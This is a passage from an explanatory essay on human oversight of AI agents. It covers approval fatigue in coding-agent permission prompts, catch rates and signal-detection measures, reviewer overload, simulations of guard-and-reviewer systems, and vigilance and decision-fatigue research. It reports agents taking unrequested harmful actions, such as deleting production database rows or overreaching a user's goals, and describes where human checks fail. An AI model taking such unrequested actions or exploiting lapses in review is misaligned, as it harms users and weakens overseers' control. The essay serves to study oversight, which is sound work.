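Even if the decline is real, the testers could have become worse at telling dangerous commands from harmless ones, or more willing to accept commands of either kind. We can't tell which without the false rejection rate, which is missing. Suppose the testers rejected 3% of harmless commands early on, the same share of prompts that Claude Code users reject. If that rate held all session, d′ fell from about 0.9 to 0.2, so late in a session the testers could barely tell dangerous commands from harmless ones. If it dropped to 0.5%, d′ stayed at 0.9 and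 c rose from 1.4 to 2.1, and only this rise in c would be drift toward acceptance in the strict sense.

### Nothing to lose

The testers had no stake in the code, so they would lose nothing by approving a destructive command in an environment built for the study. A paid participant may also care mostly about finishing. They might have read more slowly with their own files at risk. But knowing that someone was watching probably made them more careful, and the experiment gives no way to tell which effect was larger.

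Anthropic was also justifying a change to its product, and a low human catch rate was its best argument. This doesn't make the counts doubtful, but it would be useful for someone outside the company to repeat the experiment with developers working on their own projects.

The company offers some evidence from real projects. In May and June 2026 it examined sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review, using only accounts that had agreed to share their data, and had a model grade the harm in each. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a production database, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. The manual-approval figure shows that some serious harm gets past people even when they have something to lose. Users mostly chose their own mode, so the two groups may have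 differed in skill and in how risky their work was. The figures also don't show what share of dangerous commands users caught, because nobody counted the ones they rejected.

### What "approval fatigue" means

Anthropic calls the problem approval fatigue, a term that describes a loss of attention but doesn't identify its cause. The cause could be fatigue in the strict sense (a decline that rest reverses), habituation to prompts that all look alike, or well-founded trust in the agent.

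Anthropic put the share of Claude Code permission prompts that users approve at 93% in March 2026 and at 97% in August. If the two figures are comparable, the rejection rate fell by more than half in five months. Anthropic takes the 97% as a sign that many users approve prompts reflexively, though it grants that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands. The rejection rate could also have fallen because the model improved.

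Many commands run without an approval prompt because users have written standing rules that allow them. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had created such a rule for shell commands, and that share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Most of these rules were extremely broad. About 5% of users allowed every shell command, and another 43% allowed anything that runs through an interpreter such as Python, which is just as permissive in practice because a Python script can delete files or send them elsewhere. At some point, 62% of users had either bypassed permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off.

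These figures must partly reflect a drift toward acceptance. But a rule stays in the settings until someone removes it, so one that a user adds in a moment of impatience can exempt their commands for months. The share of users with a rule would therefore tend to grow even if nobody became more impatient. A small study suggests that impatience is a common motive. When *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) screened 16 participants for an experiment on permissions, 13 said they used "Always Allow" to dismiss prompts, and only 3 read the prompts carefully.

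### Why do users reject plans?

Claude Code can also present a plan for approval before it starts work. Users reject 39% of these plans, compared with 3% of permission prompts, so they are evidently willing to refuse the agent even though they approve nearly all of its commands.

One likely reason is that users care more about the plan than about individual commands. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions and found that people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it. When users review a plan, they are checking the part of the work they want to control, while commands involve the part they have mostly left to the agent.

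Plans are also easier to judge. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) compares the approval mechanisms of existing products and finds that plans and previews of file changes give the user the most information, while the typical permission prompt, a raw command on a single line, gives the least.

The timing of human checks may also matter. *Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use* (2026) studied posts by users of OpenClaw, an AI agent for everyday tasks. Users were happy to set limits before a run or check the outcome afterwards, but they objected when the agent stopped midway to ask about a step they had already approved. Once someone has accepted a plan, later prompts may feel redundant.

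The contrast suggests that users haven't stopped reviewing altogether. It is weaker evidence against tiredness, because plans tend to come before the long, tiring run of commands. It also doesn't show that users are good at catching dangerous plans. They may reject a plan because it solves the wrong problem or because they have thought of something better, and more than 3% of plans may well deserve rejection for those reasons.

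### Do experienced users watch more closely?

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, published in February 2026 when manual approval was still the default, compares Claude Code users by how many sessions they had. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20% of their sessions, and those with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns, compared with 5% for users with around 10 sessions (a turn is one stretch of work between starting and stopping).

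Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy. Beginners approve each action in advance, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work, monitor it and step in when something goes wrong. On this view, good oversight means being able to intervene when it matters, and fewer manual approvals are no cause for alarm.

The same figures could also arise if users watched the agent less than before. A user who sees a prompt for every command can stop one by rejecting it, but once the prompts are off, the only way to stop a command is to interrupt the agent. Interruptions would therefore rise as people switched off prompts. Anthropic adds that experienced users may be attempting harder tasks, which need more human input, and that the default settings pushed beginners toward approval. People who distrusted the agent may also have stopped using it long before reaching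 750 sessions.

The reasons for interrupting suggest that users were mostly steering the work. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), and next most often because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). Anthropic's list of common reasons has no separate entry for stopping a dangerous action.

*SWE-chat* (2026), a separate collection of real coding-agent sessions, reports similar results. Users interrupted Claude Code in 3.5% to 5.2% of turns, depending on how they were working. They pushed back far more often once the agent had finished, after about 46% of their requests. Correcting the agent at that point can fix a badly written function, but it is too late to stop the agent from deleting a database.

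### An experiment with unrequested actions

People did much better in an experiment with a different kind of bad action. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an AI assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Eleven actions were necessary for the user's stated goals. The other seven were overreach, meaning they went beyond anything the user had requested.

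Yan compared three ways of handling permissions. In the first group, participants approved or denied every action. In the second, a model let some actions through and referred the other ten, including all seven cases of overreach, to the participant. In the third, participants first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories, such as spending money, and then decided only the cases their rules left open.

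| Share of prompts approved | Asked every time | Asked after screening by a model | Asked under their own rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% | 84% | 100% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35% | 50% | 61% |
| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 35% | 36% | 59% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35% | 41% | 65% |
| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 21% | 30% | 48% |
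| Buy a $25 airport lounge pass | 32% | 39% | 61% |
| Read private messages | 35% | 43% | 74% |
| **All overreach** | **40.3%** | **46.1%** | **66.8%** |

Participants who decided on every action approved 96 of 238 overreaching actions and 94% of necessary ones. If each blocked overreach counts as a catch, d′ is about 1.8 and c is about 0.7. Participants could tell the two kinds of action apart, but they leaned moderately toward approval.

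Participants who set standing rules blocked 20 percentage points less overreach than the group that decided on everything (95% interval 8 to 32). They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which sent most decisions back to the prompt, and then approved two-thirds of the overreach they saw there. Every request to read private data in the simulated day was overreach, so "never" would have blocked all of them without blocking anything legitimate, but only 10 of 35 participants chose it. When the assistant asked, participants also approved 24 of 56 overreaching actions that they had earlier said it should never take.

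Yan preregistered the main comparisons but not the analysis of approvals at the prompt. The third group saw only the actions it had marked "ask", and Yan recruited some of its members later to even out the group sizes, so the experiment can't show why this group approved more. It also didn't test for drift. Participants finished in about 11 minutes and made at most 18 decisions each.

### Why 40% and 86% are not comparable

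It would be wrong to conclude that ordinary people are twice as vigilant as professional testers. The two experiments differ in almost everything that could affect approval:

| | Anthropic's testers | Yan's participants asked every time |
|---|---|---|
| Bad actions | 1 per session | 7 of 18 |
| What made them bad | Clearly dangerous | Not requested |
| How the prompt described them | A command | Plain language, with the amount or recipient |
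| Share approved | 86% | 40% |

Someone who sees a questionable action every two or three prompts has much more reason to keep reading than someone who has just approved 50 harmless commands. Wording matters too. Anyone can understand "Permanently delete an old work timesheet", but a destructive shell command may look like the harmless ones before it.

An approval also means something different in each experiment. Almost anyone would consider it a mistake to approve a clearly dangerous command. But 88% of participants let the assistant call the airport, and they may simply have thought it was a good idea. If Yan had counted only actions that participants regretted, the share of mistakes would probably have been lower than 40%. Claude Code's 97% covers all prompts, most of which were probably harmless.

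### What developers say about their own habits

In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners who use AI agents and then surveyed 115 others, 107 of whom answered the questions about permissions. Asked how they handle permission requests, about 48% said they read them carefully, 34% said they skim them and 21% said they approve them by default (respondents could choose more than one answer). A third said they had become less careful over time.

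These are shares of people, not of prompts, so they don't conflict with a catch rate of 13.6%. Someone may sincerely report reading carefully and still miss a dangerous command. The respondents were also volunteers, many recruited through social media and professional contacts, and people tend to overstate their diligence. Salerno and colleagues think the true share who have become less careful is probably higher than a third.

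The survey also suggests that developers check some requests more carefully than others. About 77% look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 64% do so when a request is unexpected. Several interviewees pay less attention when the agent works inside a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits the damage it can do. Selective checking is sensible if dangerous requests are recognizable, but it fails when a harmful command resembles routine ones. It might also explain some of the approvals in Anthropic's experiment, where the whole environment was artificial.

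Interviewees gave different reasons for becoming less careful. One had worried about permissions at first, but the requests kept looking similar and "after that, I stopped caring", which could be habituation or trust. Another found it exhausting to read and approve each request, which sounds more like fatigue. A third saw little point in a fast agent "because every 10 seconds I have to click something". One interviewee, however, had become more cautious after reading horror stories about agents.

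Salerno and colleagues warn toolmakers not to treat repeated approvals as a stable preference, because the approvals may reflect habit, fatigue or delivery pressure. Some interviewees blamed a lack of time rather than boredom or trust. One often approves requests without much thought when rushing to deliver something, and another said there were too many requests to go through them all.

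## What happens when there is more output than time to check it?

A shortage of time lowers the catch rate. Suppose a reviewer has six hours a day for checking. With 30 outputs, each can have 12 minutes, but with 300, each can have only 72 seconds. If a proper check takes six minutes, the reviewer can properly check at most 60 of the 300, and the other 240 must wait, be refused or pass unread.

### Pass, wait or refuse

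Whether overload leads to more acceptance depends on the rule for outputs nobody has read. Suppose a reviewer receives 1,500 outputs in a five-day week, of which 300 (20%) are bad. The reviewer properly checks a random sample of 300, catching 80% of the bad outputs in that sample and wrongly rejecting 5% of the good ones.

| After one week | Unread outputs pass | Unread outputs wait | Organisation refuses unread outputs |
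|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs accepted | 1,440 (96%) | 240 (16%) | 240 (16%) |
| Bad outputs that take effect | 252 | 12 | 12 |
| Good outputs rejected or refused | 12 | 12 | 972 |
| Outputs still waiting | 0 | 1,200 | 0 |

If the organisation accepts unread outputs, the catch rate for the whole stream is only 16% and the false rejection rate is 1%. These rates give a d′ of 1.3 and a c of 1.7, compared with 2.5 and 0.4 for the outputs the reviewer actually read. The reviewer seems to have become less perceptive (lower d′) and more lenient (higher c), although their judgement of the outputs they read has not changed. If the organisation refuses unread outputs instead, c is about −1.3, and the same reviewer seems extremely strict.

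Holding outputs until they are checked keeps the bad ones out, but each week adds 1,200 to the backlog, which is 20 working days of checking. How long people tolerate the backlog depends on who suffers from the delay. A patent applicant can't approve their own application to avoid the wait. A coding agent also waits for permission, but its reviewer is the person who wants the work finished, and can end the wait by pressing a key.

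The reviewer could also skim all 300 outputs a day instead of checking 60 properly. Whether this is better depends on how much a quick look reveals. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) measured this for an AI reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5, by planting defects in drafts and limiting how many facts it could look up. The model caught none of the defects with no lookups, 32% with one, 48% with three and all with nine. Given nine drafts and nine lookups, it would therefore catch 11% of defects by checking one draft fully, but 32% by making one lookup in each. Its first lookup landed on the defective line about twice as often as a random one would. The test involved no people, and a quick look would catch much less when faults show up only if someone runs the code.

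### When the overload never ends

*Flow-by-Flow* generalizes this arithmetic into the condition that review can be thorough only while the number of outputs multiplied by the time needed to check each one doesn't exceed the review time available. In the example, 300 six-minute checks need 30 hours a day, and the reviewer has six. Beyond the limit, reviewers leave some outputs unread or check each one less thoroughly, so they are less likely to catch an error. The institution may not notice, because it sees only the errors that its reviewers catch.

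If the review load grows by 30% a year, doubling the staff gives reviewers only 2.6 more years before it exceeds their capacity. Better accuracy may not be enough either. If AI triples the number of applications to an agency and better screening halves its error rate, harmful approvals still rise by 50%.

The argument that review becomes nominal assumes that submission is open, that the supply of reviewers grows slowly, that a person or organisation is accountable for errors, and that there is no mechanical test of correctness. *Flow-by-Flow* excludes a hospital where a fixed staff uses AI to diagnose its own patients, because the hospital controls the caseload. It also describes its capacity condition as an uncalibrated hypothesis, so nobody has yet measured the limit in any of these fields.

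Overload makes review nominal when an institution neither limits what comes in nor lets it wait. Under the paper's proposed remedy, an institution would cap its reviewers' hours, count a submission as complete only after a full review, and carry unfinished work over to the next period. If more work arrived, the backlog would grow, but each review would stay thorough. Institutions can also turn work away openly, as the preprint server arXiv did in 2026 when it limited each submitter to two submissions a month.

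*Flow-by-Flow* also cites evidence from patent examiners, who get fewer hours for each application when they are promoted. After a promotion, examiners searched less and granted more patents, and those patents were less valid on average. The applications were not AI output, and promotion may change an examiner's habits in other ways, but these were experts doing their real jobs, and they accepted more when they had less time for each item.

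### Signing without reading

In 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that doctors at Cigna, a large US health insurer, signed claim denials far faster than anyone could read a file. An algorithm compared the diagnosis on each claim with a list of approved tests and procedures, and company doctors then signed the resulting denials in batches. Over two months of 2022, they denied more than 300,000 claims, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That is about 100 hours of work, whereas spending six minutes on each would have taken 30,000 hours. One doctor denied 121,000 claims in those two months.

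Accepting the algorithm's output here meant refusing to pay a patient's claim. Cigna had previously paid for some of these tests without review, including, in 2014, every claim for a certain nerve test. It then added that nerve test to the list, expecting to deny 17,800 more claims a year and save $2.4 million. According to the former employees, nobody read the files before or after the change.

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and said the system was meant to speed up payment for routine screenings. It also denied that its doctors could reject claims without examining them, but did not answer detailed questions about the numbers. One patient appealed the denial of a $350 blood test, and seven months after the test an outside doctor ruled that it had been medically necessary. Cigna eventually paid. But Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal, so appeals could correct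 few mistakes.

Cigna planned from the start for its doctors to sign denials without opening files. According to the former executive who developed the system, Cigna would have had to hire many more doctors to review each denial by hand. Because there was no earlier period of careful checking, the case is not evidence that reviewers become less careful over time.

### Does a time limit make people accept wrong advice?

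Researchers can shorten the time for each decision without making the session longer or more tiring. In some experiments, people then accept more bad advice, but in others there is no clear increase.

Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2023) found the largest increase, in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*. They gave 316 people logic puzzles about which medicine to prescribe to a sick alien. The AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, an acceptable but inferior one 20% of the time and a wrong one 20% of the time. Some participants saw no timer, while others saw a 20-minute countdown and a recommended limit of 60 seconds per puzzle. Among people who saw the advice together with the puzzle, timers cut the average time from 76 seconds to 41, and agreement with inferior or wrong advice rose from 41% to 59%.

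The increase depended on how the advice arrived:

| Agreement with inferior or wrong advice | No timers | Timers |
|---|---|---|
| Advice shown with the puzzle | 41% | 59% |
| Advice shown after a first answer | 36% | 44% |
| Format varied between puzzles | 50% | 44% |

Only the first of these rises is statistically clear. In an earlier experiment, Swaroop and colleagues had 159 people alternate between timed and untimed blocks. When the advice came with the puzzle, people agreed with bad advice 56% of the time with timers and 51% without, a difference that chance could explain. However, people who had worked under a timer kept working faster after it was gone. If reviewers do the same, a busy week could affect their checking after the queue has cleared.

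Swaroop and colleagues also cite work by Cao and colleagues, in which people made a decision, saw the AI's advice and could then revise their answer. Giving them less time to revise usually made them rely on the AI less. This makes sense if hurried people settle for whichever answer takes the least effort, which here was the one they had already given.

Professionals under time pressure can rely more on AI without abandoning correct judgements for its wrong advice more often. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. The experts first worked alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimates. They had a 10-second countdown for half the images. The researchers counted how often wrong advice moved an expert from the correct side of a clinically important 25% threshold to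 the wrong side. This happened in 19 of 280 assessments (7%) with the countdown and the same number without it.

But the weight the experts gave the AI's estimate rose from 0.48 to 0.54, on a scale where 0 means ignoring it and 1 means adopting it. When wrong advice overturned a correct judgement, the final estimate was off by an average of 28 percentage points under time pressure and 19 without it. With so few cases, the experiment could easily have missed a rise of three or four points in how often this happened.

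*Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* found a similar pattern among people who used a facial recognition system to help them decide whether two faces matched. They relied on the system more under time pressure, but did not accept significantly more of its errors. When it was wrong, seeing its answer reduced their accuracy by 44% under high pressure, 45% under medium pressure and 31% under low pressure. The system made only two errors at each level of pressure, so the experiment had little chance of detecting a real difference.

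In *Offloading Score*, Padmakumar, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) gave 40 freelance developers either one hour or four to build a web application with any AI tools they liked. They estimated that AI saved developers 45% of the steps in their work with the short deadline and 31% with the long one. Developers also kept a larger share of the AI-written code with the short deadline (15% against 5%), but this difference was not statistically significant. The share of code kept is also a crude measure of acceptance, because these developers were building something and not checking finished work.

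More time does not always make people check carefully. In *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (2026), people with enough time evaluated sources better than people in a hurry. But even with enough time, those who could use a language model throughout scored 34% on judging whether sources were trustworthy, compared with 44% for those without one.

Together, these experiments provide good evidence that time pressure makes people rely more on AI, and weaker evidence that it makes them accept more of its mistakes. They provide little evidence about the effect of long queues. As Rosbach and colleagues point out, pressure in a clinic usually comes from the number of cases rather than a countdown on each one.

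### Can sending less to the reviewer catch more?

If the reviewer is overloaded, an organisation could send them fewer outputs. *Oversight Has a Capacity* uses a simulation to explore when this would make an AI agent safer. It assumes that the reviewer's reliability r, the chance of catching a dangerous action, depends on ℓ, the number of actions reviewed so far:

r(ℓ) = max(r_min, 1 − slope × max(0, ℓ − C))

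C is the reviewer's capacity, the number of actions they can review before they become less reliable. Each review beyond C lowers their chance of catching a dangerous action by two percentage points (a slope of 0.02), until it reaches the minimum, r_min, of 0.2. With a capacity of 25, the reviewer catches every dangerous action among the first 25, has a 60% chance of catching one at the 45th review, and has a 20% chance from the 65th onward.

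The simulation runs through 125 agent actions, 83 of which the author had labelled as needing approval or blocking. A guard program scores each action for risk and refers those above a threshold to the reviewer, while the rest run unchecked. The author varied the threshold to find the safest share to refer:

| Reviewer's capacity (C) | Safest share to refer | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if the guard refers everything |
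|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Referring every action to the reviewer is worse because harmless actions use up the reviewer's reliable early reviews. Referring too few is also dangerous because the guard then lets more bad actions run without a human check.

The author assumed the reliability curve's slope, floor and capacities rather than measuring them, and the result depends on reliability declining. If reliability stayed constant at any level above zero, referring everything would always stop the largest number of dangerous actions. The model also starts with a perfect reviewer, whereas Anthropic's testers missed most dangerous commands even early in a session. Two-thirds of the simulated actions were dangerous, far more than in ordinary use, so the percentages don't apply to real agents. If the dangerous actions were spread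 evenly through the list, the formula would let about 52% of them through at a capacity of 25 with everything referred, so the 57% probably reflects dangerous actions that came late.

A shortage of time can produce the same effect even if the reviewer's performance doesn't decline. Suppose a reviewer has time for 60 checks a day but receives 300 outputs, 60 of them bad, and unread outputs pass. Checking 60 at random catches about 10 bad ones. If a screening program instead refers only 60 outputs, including half of the bad ones, the reviewer can check them all properly and catches 24. The program lets 30 bad outputs through without review, but the total number that take effect still falls from about 50 to 36. If unread outputs were held until someone checked them, referring everything would be safer, though much slower.

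### Systems that track the reviewer's state

Learning to defer is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns which cases the AI should handle and which should go to a person. Most of this work treats the person's accuracy as constant. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) instead lets accuracy change with the number of cases the person has handled.

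In Zhang and colleagues' model, a person's accuracy rises during a short warm-up, then falls along an S-shaped curve to a floor. In one example, accuracy starts at 80%, peaks at 95% early in the session, drops to about 73% by the halfway point if the person handles every case, and then approaches 50%. The person recovers fully between sessions but not during them. In simulations, a system trained with these curves made more accurate decisions overall than systems that assumed constant human accuracy. The curve's shape has some support in psychology, but Zhang and colleagues did not fit it to data from people reviewing AI output.

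The two models also differ in how a tired person behaves. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, a tired reviewer approves by reflex, while in the model of Zhang and colleagues, a tired expert picks a wrong answer at random. In a yes-or-no review, the tired expert would reject more good outputs as well as accept more bad ones, which is a loss of sensitivity rather than a drift toward acceptance. With 20% of outputs bad, a drop in accuracy from 95% to 50% would lower the approval rate from 77% to 50%.

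*Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) describes a system that tracks an expert's right and wrong decisions and adjusts how readily it sends them new cases. It does not assume an accuracy curve in advance. In one test, simulated experts followed the accuracy curves of real people who had labelled images, and the system again outperformed one that ignored changes over time.

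This approach could adapt to a reviewer who gets worse for any reason, including lack of time. But it works only if someone later finds out which of the reviewer's decisions were right. In ordinary review, that means planting errors on purpose or waiting for faults to appear.

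## Do reviewers tire, or do they stop noticing?

A system that tracks a reviewer's mistakes can respond when the reviewer starts catching fewer errors, even if nobody knows why. Preventing the decline is harder, because a tired reviewer needs a break, while one who has become habituated to the output needs something different to look at. Psychologists have studied both problems for decades, though mostly in people who were watching dials, ruling on parole or dismissing pop-up warnings.

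### Watching a clock for two hours

In 1943 the psychologist Norman Mackworth began to investigate why British radar operators were missing German submarines. Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*, describe how he imitated the job in a laboratory. Observers watched a clock hand move in regular steps and reported the occasional double jump. Over a two-hour watch, the share of double jumps they caught fell steeply in the first 30 minutes and more gradually after that. Mackworth published the result in 1948, and psychologists now call this decline the vigilance decrement.

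Catch rates fall much faster in some tasks. Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025), in *Beyond detection rate*, recommend one in which people watch a stream of images, most shown for 0.8 seconds, and respond to the few that stay about 0.3 seconds longer. Their catch rate falls within three minutes.

Fatigue doesn't quite explain why some remedies worked for Mackworth's watchers. According to Klein and Feltmate (2025), in *The vigilance decrement*, a half-hour break reduced or removed the decline, as one would expect if the watchers were tired. But so did a telephone call, and so did telling people how well they were doing, though neither offers much rest. Urging them to pay attention had no effect. In a later experiment, a 30-second interruption every five minutes greatly reduced the decline. One early theory held that watchers habituate to the repeated harmless events, in which case an interruption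 might help by breaking the monotony. Klein and Feltmate doubt that any single theory will explain the decrement, and expect several causes to operate at once.

### Do watchers see less or report less?

In review, a bad output corresponds to the double jump and a rejection to the watcher's report. A watcher's catch rate can fall because sensitivity (d′) falls or because the criterion (c) rises. Psychologists call a watcher with a higher c "more conservative" because they report less, but a reviewer who is more conservative in this sense rejects less and accepts more. If vigilance declines because c rises, the decline is drift toward acceptance in the strict sense.

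Researchers began to disagree in 1963 about whether the watcher's criterion or sensitivity changes. Donald Broadbent and Margaret Gregory concluded that watchers' criteria became more conservative while their sensitivity held steady. In the same year, Jane Mackworth and M. M. Taylor found that sensitivity fell. By the late 1970s the evidence favoured a change in the criterion. John Swets, one of the developers of signal detection theory, reviewed dozens of studies and found that the criterion, c, nearly always rose, while sensitivity fell in only some of them, by about 20%. Raja Parasuraman then proposed that sensitivity falls only when events come quickly and the watcher has to compare each one with a remembered standard, such as the normal loudness of a tone.

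In 1995 a meta-analysis by See and colleagues reopened the question. It covered 138 experimental conditions from 42 studies and found a loss of sensitivity in the great majority, including many where Parasuraman's rule would have predicted none. Thomson and colleagues later objected that much of the apparent loss could come from how researchers measure it.

Their objection concerns false alarms, which correspond to false rejections in review. People catch fewer targets whether d′ falls or c rises, but they raise more false alarms in the first case and fewer in the second. The false alarm rate can therefore distinguish the two, but in most vigilance tasks it starts so close to zero that it can't fall much further, which Skinner and Giesbrecht call a floor effect.

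Suppose a reviewer's sensitivity stays the same all day while the criterion rises, and a tester checks 100 good outputs in the morning and 100 in the afternoon:

| | Morning | Afternoon |
|---|---|---|
| True d′ | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| True c | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| Catch rate | 69% | 50% |
| False rejection rate | 0.6% | 0.1% |
| Most likely number of false rejections in 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Measured d′ | 3.1 | 2.6 |
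| Measured c | 1.0 | 1.3 |

The tester will probably see no false rejections in the morning or the afternoon, and the usual correction for zero counts then gives the same false rejection rate for both. Since the catch rate has fallen and the false rejection rate seems unchanged, the tester wrongly concludes that the reviewer has become less perceptive. With 10,000 good outputs in each half of the day, the expected number of false rejections would be about 62 in the morning and 14 in the afternoon, and the shift in the criterion would be obvious.

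Anthropic's test of permission prompts probably produced enough data to detect such a shift, if someone pooled the testers' rejections of harmless commands across all sessions.

Thomson and colleagues tested their objection with a task that provokes more false alarms. People watched a series of words and responded to the names of four-legged animals. For one group, the other words included names of animals without four legs, which were easy to mistake for targets. The researchers compared responses to the targets and these lures, and found that the criterion had risen but sensitivity had not fallen. Critics replied that Thomson and colleagues had ignored large parts of the literature, and Klein and Feltmate agree that it would be wrong to dismiss sensitivity loss altogether.

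Watchers may also stop looking for a while because they are daydreaming or nearly asleep. These lapses reduce both catches and false alarms, so they can look like a higher criterion and lower sensitivity. One recent analysis separated lapses from changes in criterion and sensitivity by comparing how people responded to targets of different strengths early and late in a task. Late in the task, sensitivity was lower, the criterion was higher and lapses were more common. When other researchers applied the method to a larger dataset, lapses accounted for what had looked like a loss of sensitivity. Hemmerich and colleagues conclude that later studies of this kind support only the change in criterion and the lapses.

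The effect of a reviewer's lapse in attention depends on the system. A permission prompt waits for an answer, so a user who stops paying attention for a minute only delays the agent, unless they keep pressing "approve" without reading and let a bad command through.

### Learning that faults are rare

The criterion may rise without tiredness if watchers start out expecting too many targets, notice that few appear, and report them less often. Klein and Feltmate say that an analysis of 30 published studies strongly supported this account. In a 1969 experiment by Alan Baddeley and Peter Colquhoun, targets made up between 2% and 36% of events. When targets were more common, people caught more of them but also raised more false alarms.

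A reviewer who looks for faults in the first 50 outputs of the day and finds none could raise the criterion for the same reason, without being tired. A rest might not reverse this, because the reviewer would still know that faults are rare.

### Is reviewing like watching a clock?

A double jump lasts only a moment, and a watcher who misses it can't look again, whereas an AI's output stays on the screen until the reviewer responds. In a 1971 review, Broadbent concluded that watchers' detection does not decline when the signal remains visible. If this also holds for reviewing AI output, the classic decline in detection should matter less for someone reading a pull request than for someone watching a live feed of an agent's actions.

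Another difference is that Mackworth's observers did nothing most of the time and responded to the rare target, whereas a user of a coding agent approves almost every prompt and has to stop for the rare bad one. A closer laboratory equivalent is the Sustained Attention to Response Task, in which people press a key for every digit except one, such as three. Skinner and Giesbrecht note that performance on such tasks depends partly on inhibitory control, the ability to hold back a habitual response. Some dangerous commands may therefore get through because the user approves them out of habit before judging them. Users should often realise the mistake a second later, and a short delay before the command runs would let them cancel it.

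### Do judges deny more parole before lunch?

The vigilance decrement concerns watching for rare events, whereas decision fatigue is the idea that making one hard decision after another wears people down, so that they increasingly choose whatever is easiest. Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso (2011) provided the most famous evidence for decision fatigue in *Extraneous factors in judicial decisions*. They collected 1,112 rulings by eight Israeli judges over 50 days, mostly on requests for parole. The judges heard about 23 cases a day, at roughly six minutes each, and took two food breaks. They ruled for the prisoner in about 65% of cases at the start of a session, but that share fell to nearly zero by the end and returned to about 65% after the break.

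The judges rejected 64% of requests overall, and rejection also seems to have been the easier decision. Favourable rulings took 7.4 minutes on average, compared with 5.2 for unfavourable ones, and their written verdicts were almost twice as long. Danziger and colleagues suggested that mentally depleted judges defaulted to leaving the prisoner where he was. For someone reviewing AI output, the easier decision is usually to approve, so the same tendency would lead to more acceptance.

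The first objection was that the cases did not come in random order. Keren Weinshall-Margel and John Shapard interviewed people involved in the hearings, who said that prisoners without a lawyer usually went last in a session. These prisoners are less likely to get parole. Danziger and colleagues replied that the decline remained after they accounted for legal representation.

Glöckner (2016), in *The irrational hungry judge effect revisited*, objected that the effect was too large to be plausible. A fall from 65% to 5% is an effect of 1.96 on Cohen's d, the scale psychologists use to compare effects, where 0.8 counts as large. When 23 laboratories jointly tested mental depletion in 2,142 people, they found an effect of 0.04, which they could not distinguish from zero.

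Glöckner then showed how a consistent judge could produce much of the decline. His simulated judge hears cases in random order, grants 36% of them on their merits, and stops for a break after about an hour. The judge avoids starting a case that looks too long for the time left. With five minutes left, only 12% of the cases that deserve parole would fit, compared with 46% of the others. The last cases of a session are therefore mostly quick denials, and the longer cases wait until after the break. Glöckner estimated that such planning could explain a drop of 15 to 45 percentage points, but not the whole effect.

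Records of AI review can contain the same artefact. Suppose that approving a prompt takes five seconds, while rejecting one and explaining why takes two minutes. A user who rejects 3% of prompts will reach the 300th in about 42 minutes, while one who rejects 10% will need about 82. If sessions last an hour, only the first user will get that far. The approval rate will then seem to rise among later prompts, even though neither user has changed.

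New data suggest the decline in judges' parole approvals was real but smaller than it first appeared. Meier, Levav and colleagues (2025), in *Early Release via Parole and Recidivism*, analysed 804 newly collected rulings from the same Israeli setting. The share of prisoners who got parole fell from about 60% to about 30% over a session. The decline did not depend on whether a lawyer was present, and tests of Glöckner's predictions gave little sign that planning was the main cause. Two of the four authors had also worked on the original study. Accounts of how the cases were ordered still conflict. The 2011 paper attributes the order mainly to when lawyers arrived, while the 2025 paper cites officials who said the prison service set it at random.

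Meier and colleagues don't claim to know the cause, and mention hunger and bad mood as alternatives to mental fatigue. Neither study measures how well judges distinguished suitable parole candidates from unsuitable ones, so a judge who denies more requests late in a session may have become stricter, less discerning or both.

### Nurses at the same hour of the day

A much better test of decision fatigue found almost no sign of it. Andersson, Lindberg and colleagues (2025), in *No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare*, studied nurses on Sweden's medical advice line. The nurses rated how urgently each caller needed to see someone in person, on a five-level scale from "wait" to "immediately". The final sample had 231,076 calls and 174 nurses.

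This was a registered report, so the journal accepted the hypotheses and analysis plan before the researchers had access to the data. That order matters because researchers can attribute almost any trend over a working day to decision fatigue once they have seen it. They could say that doctors who prescribed more antibiotics in the afternoon were too tired to refuse, or that doctors who prescribed fewer were too tired to write the prescription.

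Andersson and colleagues predicted that tired nurses would more often give their usual rating for the type of complaint. They also predicted that tired nurses would rate calls as more urgent on average, since that is the safe choice for a nurse who doesn't want to ask more questions.

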